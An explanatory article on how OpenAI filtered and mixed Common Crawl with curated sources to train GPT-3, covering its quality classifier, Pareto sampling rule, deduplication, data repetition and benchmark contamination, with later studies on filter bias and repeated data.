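# Filtered Common Crawl in GPT-3's training data

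## What GPT-3 was trained on and how much came from Common Crawl

GPT-3 is a language model that the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design.

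The eight GPT-3 models learned from text in a stage called pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each token in a large body of text from the ones before it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers measure training text in tokens. Each model processed 300 billion tokens.

Most of that text came from Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit that has crawled the web since 2008 and makes the pages available for free. Its archive is also called Common Crawl. The October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

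Common Crawl's archive is a partial, mostly unfiltered copy of the web. Baack (2024) interviewed the organisation's director and main crawl engineer for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, directly or indirectly. Staff fight spam but deliberately leave other content in so that researchers can study things like hate speech, which means anyone who wants clean text has to filter the archive themselves.

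### Why OpenAI distrusted the raw pages

OpenAI had decided against using Common Crawl to train GPT-2, its 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported "significant data quality issues" in the archive, which had been an obvious source because OpenAI wanted text as varied as possible. Trinh and Le had earlier found many of its documents mostly unintelligible, and OpenAI saw the same problem in its own first experiments. Trinh and Le got their best results from a small subset of pages that resembled the test they wanted to pass. Radford and colleagues decided against this approach because they did not want to assume in advance which tasks the model would face.

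WebText is a collection of web pages selected through Reddit, a discussion site. It drew on pages linked from Reddit posts that had at least 3 karma, a score that depends on other users' votes. Some 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 GB of text, after duplicates were removed and some cleaning was done. All Wikipedia pages were excluded because many tests draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

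This method is limited because people on Reddit link to only a tiny part of the web. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues added links from January to October 2018, but the enlarged collection, WebText2, was still only 96 GB, or 22.9 billion tokens. Training on 300 billion tokens from WebText2 alone would have meant going through it about thirteen times.

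Meanwhile, other companies were cleaning Common Crawl itself. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), from Google, introduced C4, a collection cleaned with hand-written rules. The rules included keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark and dropping any page with fewer than five sentences or with a curly bracket, a likely sign of computer code. A model trained on English pages without these cleaning rules scored lower than the same model trained on C4 in all seven sets of tests. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, it scored 68.0 instead of 71.4. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019), from Facebook, scored each page by how well a small language model trained on Wikipedia could predict it, then sorted the pages of each language into three equal parts without deleting any.

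Brown and colleagues reached much the same judgement. In their experience, unfiltered or lightly filtered versions of Common Crawl tend to be of lower quality than curated collections, though the remark comes without figures. They responded in three ways:

- They kept pages that resembled a set of good texts, the reference corpora, and used a quality classifier to find them.
- They removed documents that overlapped heavily with others, both within a source and across sources (fuzzy deduplication).
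- They added curated collections to the web pages: WebText2, two collections of books and the English Wikipedia.

### From 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes

OpenAI started with 41 monthly shards of Common Crawl covering 2016 to 2019. Brown and colleagues report that these held 45 TB of compressed text before filtering and 570 GB after, which is roughly 400 billion tokens when split by byte-pair encoding.

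The reported 570 GB and 400 billion tokens are inconsistent if the 570 GB is plain text, because they imply only 1.4 bytes per token. OpenAI's tokens are much longer on average. The WebText2 figures from Kaplan and colleagues, who used the same kind of tokenizer, imply 4.2 bytes per token. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would take up about 1.7 TB, three times the reported size.

So the 570 GB is probably a compressed size too, since a factor of three is about what compression achieves on Common Crawl's text. Wenzek and colleagues counted 24 TB of uncompressed text in the February 2019 crawl, while Common Crawl's *December 2019 crawl archive now available* (2019) lists 8 tebibytes of compressed text for a crawl ten months later. If both of OpenAI's figures are compressed sizes, the filtered text is about 1.3 percent of what the company started with.

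That is 1.3 percent of the 45 TB, not of everything Common Crawl gathered in those years. If all 41 crawls had been the size of the one for December 2019, their compressed text would have come to about 360 TB, eight times what OpenAI started with. OpenAI either took only part of each crawl or discarded much of the text before measuring it, but Brown and colleagues do not explain which.

### The training mix

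OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a mix of the filtered pages and the four curated sources. In the table below, the token counts, weights and printed epochs come from Brown and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from their numbers. A source's weight is the share of training examples that OpenAI drew from it. An epoch is one full pass through a source, so 0.44 epochs means the model was trained on less than half of it.

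| Source | Tokens (billions) | Weight | Epochs as printed | Epochs recalculated | Share of available tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 | 60% | 0.44 | 0.44 | 82% |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4% |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2% |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 11% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1% |

The recalculated epochs follow from a simple formula:

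epochs = weight × 300 billion ÷ tokens in the source

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, of which 60 percent, or 180 billion, came from Common Crawl. That is 44 percent of the 410 billion tokens in the filtered Common Crawl dataset, so about 230 billion tokens of web text passed OpenAI's filter but were not used in training.

Published accounts disagree about Common Crawl's share because some count the text that OpenAI had available and others count the text that GPT-3 learned from. The five sources in the table hold 499 billion tokens, and Common Crawl's 410 billion is 82 percent of that. Baack accordingly writes that Common Crawl made up more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens. Others give 60 percent, which is its share of the text that GPT-3 learned from and the better figure for most purposes.

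The difference went mainly to WebText2, which has 4 percent of the tokens and 22 percent of the weight. Each WebText2 token was used 6.6 times as often as a Common Crawl token according to the printed epochs, and nearly eight times as often according to the recalculated ones. OpenAI sampled Books2 at the same rate as Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues say they sampled more often from sources they thought better, so they presumably did not rate Books2 above the filtered web pages.

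Two details do not add up. The weights sum to 101 percent, which rounding can easily produce. The 2.9 epochs for WebText2 are harder to explain, because a weight of 22 percent gives 3.5 and even the most generous rounding gives no less than 3.3. There is a plausible culprit: with the 22.9 billion tokens that Kaplan and colleagues counted in WebText2, the formula gives exactly 2.9. OpenAI may have worked out the epochs from that older count and then printed a newer, smaller one, perhaps after it had removed duplicates. (The gaps for Wikipedia and Books1 are small enough for rounding.)

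The book collections are a bigger gap in the documentation. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes them only as "two internet-based books corpora", though together they supplied about a sixth of the tokens used to train GPT-3.

### Why OpenAI repeated some sources

OpenAI had 499 billion tokens of data and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, so it did not need to repeat any text. But by the table's figures, 54 to 65 billion of those training tokens, roughly a fifth, were repeats from WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia, while about 260 billion tokens of Common Crawl and Books2 went unused.

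Repeating text during training risks overfitting, in which a model memorises the text instead of learning general patterns. Brown and colleagues say they accepted a little overfitting in exchange for better text. They report no experiment with other weights, so the 60 percent for Common Crawl and 22 percent for WebText2 appear to be judgement calls.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* had already compared repeated, selected text with new, less selective text, though on a far smaller model than GPT-3. The Google researchers imitated WebText by taking twelve months of Common Crawl, cleaning it with the C4 rules and keeping only pages that had appeared on Reddit, which left 17 GB. Their 220-million-parameter model trained on 34 billion tokens, which meant going through this collection about eight times. It still did slightly better than the same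 model trained on fresh C4 text in four of the seven sets of tests, and slightly worse in the three that measured translation. Repeated text that Reddit users had picked was thus about as good as new text that had only passed the C4 rules.

The same researchers then trained models on smaller portions of C4 to test how much repetition a model can tolerate. With 64 passes through the reduced data, the SuperGLUE score was 72.0, no worse than the 71.4 on the full set. It fell to 70.0 at 256 passes and 59.3 at 4,096. OpenAI's two or three passes are far fewer, but the comparison makes them look safer than it should. The Google model learned by filling in randomly chosen gaps, which changed with every pass, whereas GPT-3 always had to predict the next token.

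### Later evidence on how many repeats are harmless

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied repetition in models that work as GPT-3 does. They trained more than 400 of them, with up to 9 billion parameters. One with 8.7 billion went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss (the error in predicting text it had not seen) ended only 0.5 percent above that of an equal model that read 178 billion different tokens once. From such runs they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated collection is worth:

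D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Repeated tokens are worth almost as much as new ones when R is small, but their value falls towards zero as R grows. At the epoch counts published for GPT-3, repeated tokens keep about 94 percent of the value of new ones for WebText2 and about 92 percent for Wikipedia. If the formula holds for a model of GPT-3's size, OpenAI lost very little by repeating data.

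Newer results are less comfortable. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated with fresh text from Common Crawl in models of 23 to 361 million parameters. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so it was nearly free. After that the value depended on how much text a model had read for its size. They estimate the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones:

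critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

In their runs, this was four or five epochs for models with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had only 1.7 tokens per parameter. For that ratio, the formula gives about 3.1 epochs, which is close to the number GPT-3 was trained for on WebText2 and Wikipedia.

That number is not a reliable estimate for GPT-3, because Chai and Xiong fitted the formula to runs that had at least 5 tokens per parameter and repeated the entire training set, while about four fifths of GPT-3's training text was not a repeat. Still, a very large model trained on a modest amount of text seems to have less room for repeats than the 2023 formula implies.

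OpenAI repeated data from only three of GPT-3's sources, which total 34 billion tokens. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, revisits an earlier finding by Hernandez and colleagues that repeating a small fraction of the training data makes a model worse at predicting new text, and that the damage does not simply grow with the number of repeats. Chai and Xiong found that the same amount of repetition does more harm when it is concentrated in fewer samples.

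Experiments on repeated data can involve far more repetition than GPT-3's training did, though. In one that Chai and Xiong describe, Chudnovsky and colleagues replayed a tenth of the training tokens up to 20,000 times, while no source in GPT-3's mix went past three and a half passes. Repetition probably did GPT-3 little harm, but it is hard to tell how little, since even the largest models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained had about a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3.

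## How the quality classifier chose pages

OpenAI's quality classifier is a small model that compares the words on a web page with the words in the reference corpora and gives the page a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI then chose at random which pages to keep in the training data, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept. Brown and colleagues describe the classifier in a short appendix.

### From words to a score

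OpenAI first turned each page into numbers using two standard tools from Apache Spark, a program for processing large amounts of data on many computers at once. One tool splits the text into words and the other counts them.

The web contains too many different words, names and misspellings to give each its own position in a list of counts. Apache Spark's *HashingTF* instead assigns positions by hashing. A fixed formula turns each word into a large number, and the remainder after dividing that number by the length of the list is the word's position. Each time the word occurs, the count at that position goes up by one. The list has 262,144 positions by default, but Brown and colleagues do not say what length they used.

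Every page thus becomes a list of the same length but loses some information. Unrelated words can share a position in the list. The list also doesn't record word order, so a page and a scrambled copy of it would get the same score.

The classifier itself is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, and each w is a weight that determines how much the words counted at that position raise or lower the page's score. The constant b is the total before the weighted counts are added. The formula converts the final total to a number between 0 and 1.

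The classifier learned its weights w and bias b from labeled examples. OpenAI took the positive examples from collections such as the original WebText, Wikipedia and a corpus of web books, and the negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. Each label depended only on where the text came from, so nobody had to read or grade the pages.

Using unfiltered Common Crawl pages as negative examples takes little effort, but it means that many good pages are labeled as negatives. The classifier's score therefore measures how much more a page's vocabulary resembles the reference corpora than the web at large. The method does not check whether a page is true, well argued or even coherent.

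### A weighted draw for each page

OpenAI kept a page if it passed this test:

np.random.pareto(9) > 1 − score

The left-hand side is a function from NumPy, a mathematics library for the Python programming language. It draws a random number that is never below zero, usually small and occasionally large. The number in brackets, which Brown and colleagues call α, sets how quickly large values become rare. The probability density is:

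p(x) = α ÷ (1 + x)^(α + 1)

Integrating this from any value t upwards gives the chance that the draw exceeds t, which is (1 + t)^−α. With α = 9 and t = 1 − score, the rule becomes:

chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^−9

| Score | Chance of keeping the page | Roughly one page in |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 19% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 38 |
| 0.25 | 0.65% | 154 |
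| 0 | 0.2% | 512 |

A page's chance of being kept falls quickly as its score drops from the top of the scale. A page that scores about 0.92 has an even chance, and the filter will probably discard one that scores 0.8.

Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring documents but also some that were unlike the reference corpora. The draw provides both, whereas a fixed cutoff, though simpler, would have removed every page below it. On a crawl of this size, the low-scoring exceptions can be numerous. About 2,000 of every million pages with a score of 0 would survive, the same number as from 4,600 pages with a score of 0.9.

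OpenAI set α to 9 so that the scores of the surviving pages would be distributed like the classifier's scores on WebText, whose pages evidently did not all score close to 1. A lower α would have kept many more low-scoring pages. At α = 1, a page with a score of 0.5 has a 67 percent chance of staying. Brown and colleagues do not report how closely the distributions matched or what happened at other values of α.

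### Whether the filter improved the model

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives only one sentence of evidence that the filter helped. It reports that filtering improved the loss on a range of "out-of-distribution generative text samples", meaning that a model got better at predicting text unlike its training data. The paper gives no figures and does not describe the samples or the models compared.

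OpenAI never released its classifier or its filtered pages, so other researchers have had to test the idea with stand-ins. These tests can show how this kind of filter behaves, but not how much OpenAI's filter helped or harmed GPT-3.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, asked whether stricter filtering always produces a better model. Gao scored pages with fastText, another small text classifier, and applied OpenAI's Pareto rule at six settings. The mildest, α = 1, discarded 41 percent of documents, and the strictest, α = 8, discarded 93 percent. Every setting produced 40 GB of text, so stricter filtering required more of the raw crawl but did not reduce the amount of training text. Gao then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set and ran the same 13 tests on all six.

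Average accuracy rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. On several tests, the results were too noisy to show a trend, or the models did little better than guessing. Accuracy on most of the others followed the same pattern as the average, and at least one milder filter beat the strictest one on almost every test.

Gao attributed the decline to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people select hard for it. Mild filtering removes obvious junk, but strict filtering leaves pages that resemble the reference corpus in ways the classifier happens to detect, whether or not the pages are good.

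To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from the kind of web pages in the reference corpus, and used it to measure the share of book-like pages in each filtered set. If the filter were picking out good writing in general, that share should have risen as junk pages were removed, since they don't resemble books. It stayed about level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. Pages resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

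OpenAI may have filtered too hard, but there is no way to tell from outside. It kept only about 1.3 percent of its text, far less than Gao's strictest setting did. However, Gao does not expect the point where stricter filtering starts to do harm to be the same for other classifiers or data. Gao's positive examples were all web pages linked from Reddit, whereas OpenAI's also included books and Wikipedia, which should have protected some of the text that Gao's filter lost. The book collections in the training mix may have made up for some of the remaining loss.

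In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple and Oxford filtered web pages with various reference corpora, keeping only the top-scoring share each time, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the pages that remained. Stricter filters generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for most reference corpora, stricter filtering improved the models' predictions of the reference corpus only up to a point and then made them worse, even though the filter was supposed to find pages like that corpus. With two of the corpora, the strictest filters gave worse predictions than no filter.

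Their explanation starts from what an ideal classifier computes when it sees equal numbers of positive and negative examples:

score = p(reference) ÷ (p(reference) + p(web))

The classifier ranks documents only by the ratio of their probability in the reference corpus to their probability in the raw crawl. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2 percent of the reference corpus and 1 percent of the crawl, while another makes up 0.5 percent of the reference corpus and 0.05 percent of the crawl. The first kind is four times as common in the reference corpus, but it scores 0.67 while the second scores 0.91. A strict filter keeps the second kind and drops the first, so the model never learns to predict much of the text it was supposed to imitate.

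The classifier in effect filters the reference corpus too, favouring the parts least like the ordinary web. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by dividing one reference corpus into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top-scoring part and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top part was also closer to the benchmark questions, which would explain why benchmark accuracy rose.

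The researchers then built a reference corpus large enough to train on directly by taking the top 20 percent of their web pages. A model trained on this corpus reached 50.1 percent accuracy. They also used the corpus as positive examples for a second, stricter filter, and a model trained on the filtered text reached 53.8 percent. So the filtered text was better training material than the text it was meant to resemble, at least for that benchmark.

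These results differ from Gao's, in which strict filtering lowered accuracy. The choice of reference corpora may explain the difference. Several of the Apple team's corpora consisted of questions and answers or educational material, which is close to what ARC-Easy tests. When the team used a collection of mathematical web pages instead, the strictest filter did reduce accuracy. Gao also averaged over a much wider range of tests. Both sets of experiments suggest that a filter helps most on tasks that resemble the text it selects.

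They also weaken OpenAI's one piece of evidence, a lower loss on some unnamed samples. If a model can get better at benchmarks while getting worse at predicting the reference text, that lower loss does little to show whether filtering made GPT-3 better at its tasks.

The Apple results may apply less strongly to GPT-3 because OpenAI did not use a cutoff. Nait Saada and colleagues also tried importance sampling, which picks web pages so that the selection as a whole matches the reference corpus. With a question-and-answer corpus as the reference, models trained on these pages predicted the reference text better than models trained on filtered pages, but had lower benchmark accuracy. OpenAI's random draw, with α set to match WebText's scores, probably falls between a cutoff and importance sampling.

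### Why the filtered pages were mostly English

GPT-3's training data was 93 percent English by word count. OpenAI had removed other languages from GPT-2's data because it doubted that such a small model could handle them. For GPT-3 it wanted more text in other languages. Brown and colleagues say that most of the data came from Common Crawl with "only quality-based filtering", and they describe no separate language filter.

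The curated sources alone cannot explain the figure. Even if every word in them was English, the filtered web pages must have been roughly 88 to 91 percent English to bring the total to 93. (The lower number assumes that OpenAI counted words in the proportions used for training, and the higher one that it counted all the text available. Both treat words and tokens as equivalent.)

The classifier itself probably removed much of the non-English text. WebText's cleaning included removing pages in other languages, according to *WebText Background*, part of the documentation for OpenWebText2, an open imitation of OpenAI's collection. The Wikipedia text in GPT-3's training mix was also in English. Common French or Japanese words would therefore have appeared almost entirely in the negative examples, and the classifier would have learned to give pages containing them lower scores. This is an inference,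 as Brown and colleagues do not discuss it or report the share of English before filtering.

### Whose writing scored well

Even among English pages, the choice of reference corpora affects whose writing gets through. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description. Their positive examples were equal amounts of Wikipedia, books and an open copy of WebText, and the negative examples came from a 2019 crawl. The rebuilt classifier was 91.7 percent accurate on text it had not seen.

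"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" tested a replica of the classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the test because they are all the same kind of publication but come from very different places, which have detailed census data. Average scores were higher where homes cost more (a correlation of 0.27) and where more adults had degrees (0.30), and lower in more rural counties (−0.30).

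Because these factors overlap, the researchers also estimated each one's effect while holding the others constant, using 968 of the schools. Each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, as was a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. Together, the factors explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

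Small differences in score can still matter under OpenAI's rule. By the researchers' estimates, scores would differ by about 12 points between a school in an entirely rural county, where a fifth of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, and one in an entirely urban county, where three fifths have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. An increase of that size, from 0.35 to 0.47, would double an article's chance of staying in the training data, from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. This calculation assumes that OpenAI's classifier produced similar scores, which nobody outside the company can check.

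Subject matter made a bigger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than those about food, other things being equal. Pieces written in the first or second person scored 5 points lower.

The scores had little to do with other ideas of good writing:

- **Accuracy.** Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had much the same scores, in a comparison of about 17,600 articles.
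- **Examiners' marks.** On 12,100 essays from an English exam for foreign students, scores barely rose with the marks (a correlation of 0.12). The essay question mattered far more, and a question about advertising produced by far the highest scores.
- **Literary prizes.** Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score below fan fiction.

A larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), had similar results. The researchers applied a version of the rebuilt classifier to pages from 10.3 million English-language websites and used each site's "about" page to find out who ran it. When they kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, 27 percent of those from news and media sites remained. When they removed only the lowest-scoring tenth, they lost a third of the pages by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, but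 scores had no significant link with a country's economic output. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, which surprised the researchers, who had expected professionally edited text to have an advantage.

Topic again had some of the strongest effects on scores. The comparison between school newspapers did not control for it, so students in wealthy cities may have scored higher partly because they wrote more about national politics. In that case the scores would depend less on how students write, but the filter would still be more likely to keep articles from wealthy cities.

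Brown and colleagues traced GPT-3's prejudices to the web as a whole. They found that the model associated 83 percent of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women, and concluded that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". The school newspaper results complicate this explanation, because GPT-3 learned from a small part of the web that OpenAI had selected for its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Some of the model's slant may come from that selection, though the filter may also have removed pages that were worse than those it kept. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how the filter affected the model's behaviour without access to OpenAI's data and classifier.

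## Removing duplicates and benchmark text

After choosing pages with the quality classifier, OpenAI removed documents that largely repeated others (fuzzy deduplication), which shrank the data by an average of 10 percent. It then tried to remove any text that also appeared in the tests it planned to give GPT-3, but a bug left some of that text in the data.

Brown and colleagues removed duplicates for two reasons. They wanted to avoid overfitting, which they considered a bigger risk for larger models, and to protect the validation set, the text that developers hold back from training to test how well a model predicts new text. If copies of that text stay in the training data, a model can memorise them, and its validation results can then overstate how well it predicts new text.

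GPT-3 predicted its training text better than its validation text, but the gap barely grew with model size or training time. Brown and colleagues concluded that the gap came mostly from the validation text being harder to predict, and that overfitting was slight. Their conclusion depends on the deduplication having worked, since undetected copies of validation text in the training data would also have kept the gap small.

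### How MinHash finds near-copies

OpenAI used MinHashLSH, a tool in Apache Spark that picks out pairs of pages likely to be similar. This avoids comparing every page with every other, which is impractical because a billion pages make about 500 quadrillion pairs.

OpenAI gave the tool the same word features as the classifier. According to Apache Spark's *Extracting, transforming and selecting features*, MinHash uses only whether a feature is present, not how often it occurs, so the tool treats each page as a set of features.

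Take two very short pages, "the shop opens at nine" and "the shop opens at noon". They share four words and contain six different words between them. Their Jaccard overlap, J, is the number of shared words divided by the total number of different words:

J = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67

A hash function gives each word an effectively random number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest number on each page. Suppose the numbers are 3 for "noon", 7 for "shop", 23 for "at", 41 for "the", 60 for "nine" and 88 for "opens". MinHash keeps 7 for the first page and 3 for the second, so the two values don't match. They would have matched if one of the four shared words had received the lowest number. Each of the six words is equally likely to get the lowest number, so the chance of a match is 4 in 6, which is J. The same reasoning works for any two pages.

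OpenAI used ten hashes. Spark combines them by "OR-amplification", which means that one agreement out of ten is enough to make a pair a candidate:

chance of becoming a candidate = 1 − (1 − J)^10

With ten hashes, the chance that two pages share at least one and become a candidate pair is 99.9 percent if their overlap (J) is 0.5, and still 65 percent if it is 0.1. The hashing step therefore misses very few real duplicates but lets through many pairs that have little in common. Spark's similarity join then computes the true distance (1 − J) for each candidate pair and returns the pairs below a user-set threshold. If OpenAI used this function, the threshold determined which pages counted as duplicates, but Brown and colleagues do not report one.

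### How much text to remove

OpenAI used MinHash to remove duplicates within each source and also removed WebText documents from Common Crawl. Otherwise GPT-3 would have seen some WebText pages more often than OpenAI intended when it gave WebText a high weight. Brown and colleagues describe no other specific comparison between sources, so copies of Wikipedia articles elsewhere on the web may have stayed in the training data. Developers usually deduplicate each source separately because it is simpler and needs less computing power, according to *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), but this leaves any overlap between sources in place.

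Later developers removed far more duplicates. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) report that deduplication removed about 10 percent of the data for GPT-3, 26 percent for the Pile (an open collection of web pages, books and other texts) and 50 percent for their own RefinedWeb. They used 9,000 hashes per document, computed on runs of five words instead of single words. Less aggressive settings, such as the Pile's 10 hashes, removed fewer duplicates and produced worse models.

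GPT-3's ten hashes were not necessarily too few, however. RefinedWeb's method divides the hashes into groups and requires every hash in at least one group to agree, which takes many hashes to do well. Spark needs only one agreement. (Penedo and colleagues describe 20 groups of 450 hashes, but that would miss almost everything short of an exact copy. They probably meant 450 groups of 20.)

OpenAI's low figure could be due to a strict threshold, or the quality filter may have already removed many duplicates. A page with a score of 0.5 had a 2.6 percent chance of passing the filter, so two copies would both have passed only 0.07 percent of the time.

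To measure the benefit of deduplication, the RefinedWeb researchers applied their method to four existing collections and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the text before and after. (OSCAR is another collection drawn from Common Crawl.)

| Collection | Text removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 8% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR, 2021 version | 11% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
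| The Pile | 45% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| OSCAR, 2022 version | 61% | 52.7% | 55.6% |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, and it rose most in the collection with the most duplicates. Biderman and colleagues had found little benefit from deduplicating the Pile for their Pythia models. Penedo and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for the difference, that duplicates on the web, such as spam, do more harm than duplicates in curated collections.

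RefinedWeb also went further than GPT-3 by removing any run of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. In a small test on an early version of the data, average accuracy rose from 43.5 percent to 46.6 percent with fuzzy deduplication (MinHash) alone, 47.2 percent with exact matching alone and 47.1 percent with both. Fuzzy deduplication, the only kind OpenAI describes, therefore gave most of the gain.

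### Whether to deduplicate across crawls

Common Crawl often revisits pages that have not changed, so the same page can appear in many monthly crawls. The RefinedWeb team kept a list of the URLs it had already used and dropped those pages when they appeared again.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested a more thorough approach on 96 crawls, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They used 112 hashes in 14 groups of 8, which gives:

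chance of a match = 1 − (1 − J^8)^14

The chance of detecting a match is 77 percent for pages with an overlap of 0.75 but only 5 percent for an overlap of 0.5, a much sharper distinction than ten hashes give in Spark. They worked backwards from the newest crawl and removed every page that matched one they had already kept. Some of the oldest crawls lost as much as 90 percent of their text, and 4 trillion tokens remained in total. Yet models trained on a sample of this text did little better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

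To find out why, the researchers trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl. One used the 31 billion tokens they had kept, and the other used the text they had removed, which they first deduplicated on its own. The removed text produced the better model. The kept text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. Good pages probably tend to stay online for years, so the method deleted them from the 2013 crawl because later crawls also contained them.

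Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's results. The FineWeb researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing pages with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing pages with fewer than about a hundred copies can worsen results.

*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor, combines the two approaches. Its developers deduplicated each language across all crawls and recorded how many copies each page had. They then used those counts to decide which pages to repeat. This helped even in languages where deduplication alone had brought little or no improvement.

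Brown and colleagues do not say whether they compared pages across their 41 crawls. They removed so little text that they are very unlikely to have cut the older crawls as heavily as the FineWeb team did in its experiment.

### How OpenAI tried to remove test questions

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions or their source text in the training data. It can inflate a model's scores, because the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. To prevent this, OpenAI compared its training data with the test and development sets of every benchmark it planned to use:

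1. It searched for sequences of 13 words that appeared in both, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.
2. It skipped any sequence that matched more than 10 training documents, since most of these were common phrases or legal boilerplate.
3. It cut out each remaining match together with a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces.
4. It threw away pieces shorter than 200 characters, and the whole document if there were more than 10 pieces.

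OpenAI had first deleted every document with even one match, but that removed too many books. For example, if a Wikipedia article used in a test quoted one line from a novel, the whole novel would be deleted. The second rule would have left a test question in the data if people had copied it onto more than ten pages.

A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. OpenAI found the bug only after training, when it checked the benchmarks for overlap with the training data. OpenAI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, and Brown and colleagues say the cost ruled out retraining. They measured the effect of the remaining overlap instead.

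### How the remaining overlap affected GPT-3's scores

For each benchmark, OpenAI flagged every example that shared a sequence of words with any training document. The sequences were 8 to 13 words long for most tests, depending on the length of the examples. OpenAI then compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the unflagged, or clean, examples. The search was deliberately broad and included the Common Crawl pages that OpenAI had not used in training.

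In a quarter of the benchmarks, OpenAI flagged more than half of the examples, but in most cases the clean score was almost the same as the overall score. The table below shows the percentages flagged, calculated from Brown and colleagues' counts.

| Benchmark | Task | Flagged | Score on all | Score on flagged | Score on clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 29% | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
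| Winograd | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 60% | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 43% | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 17% | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 93% | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |

Comparing clean examples with the whole benchmark understates the gap between clean and flagged examples, because the whole benchmark includes the flagged ones. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored nearly 11 points higher on flagged examples than on clean ones, a gap far too large to be chance. Brown and colleagues still doubted that memorisation was the cause. OpenAI had assembled the training data before the PIQA test set came out, although the data included some web pages that the question writers had used. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop on the clean examples. The questions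 that people had copied from the web may have been easier. Brown and colleagues could not prove this, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

They did the same for Winograd after finding 132 of its 273 problems in the training data, though in a different format from the test. The 4-point gap between flagged and clean examples is small enough to be due to chance. The main text puts the share of flagged examples at 45 percent, but the counts in the appendix give 60 percent. LAMBADA also had substantial real contamination, but it made almost no difference to the score.

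For DROP and two other reading tests, OpenAI flagged more than 90 percent of the examples. In every match OpenAI inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers. GPT-3 is given the passage during the test anyway, so having seen it before gives it little advantage. DROP's low score on unflagged examples is based on only 638 of them, which may differ from the rest.

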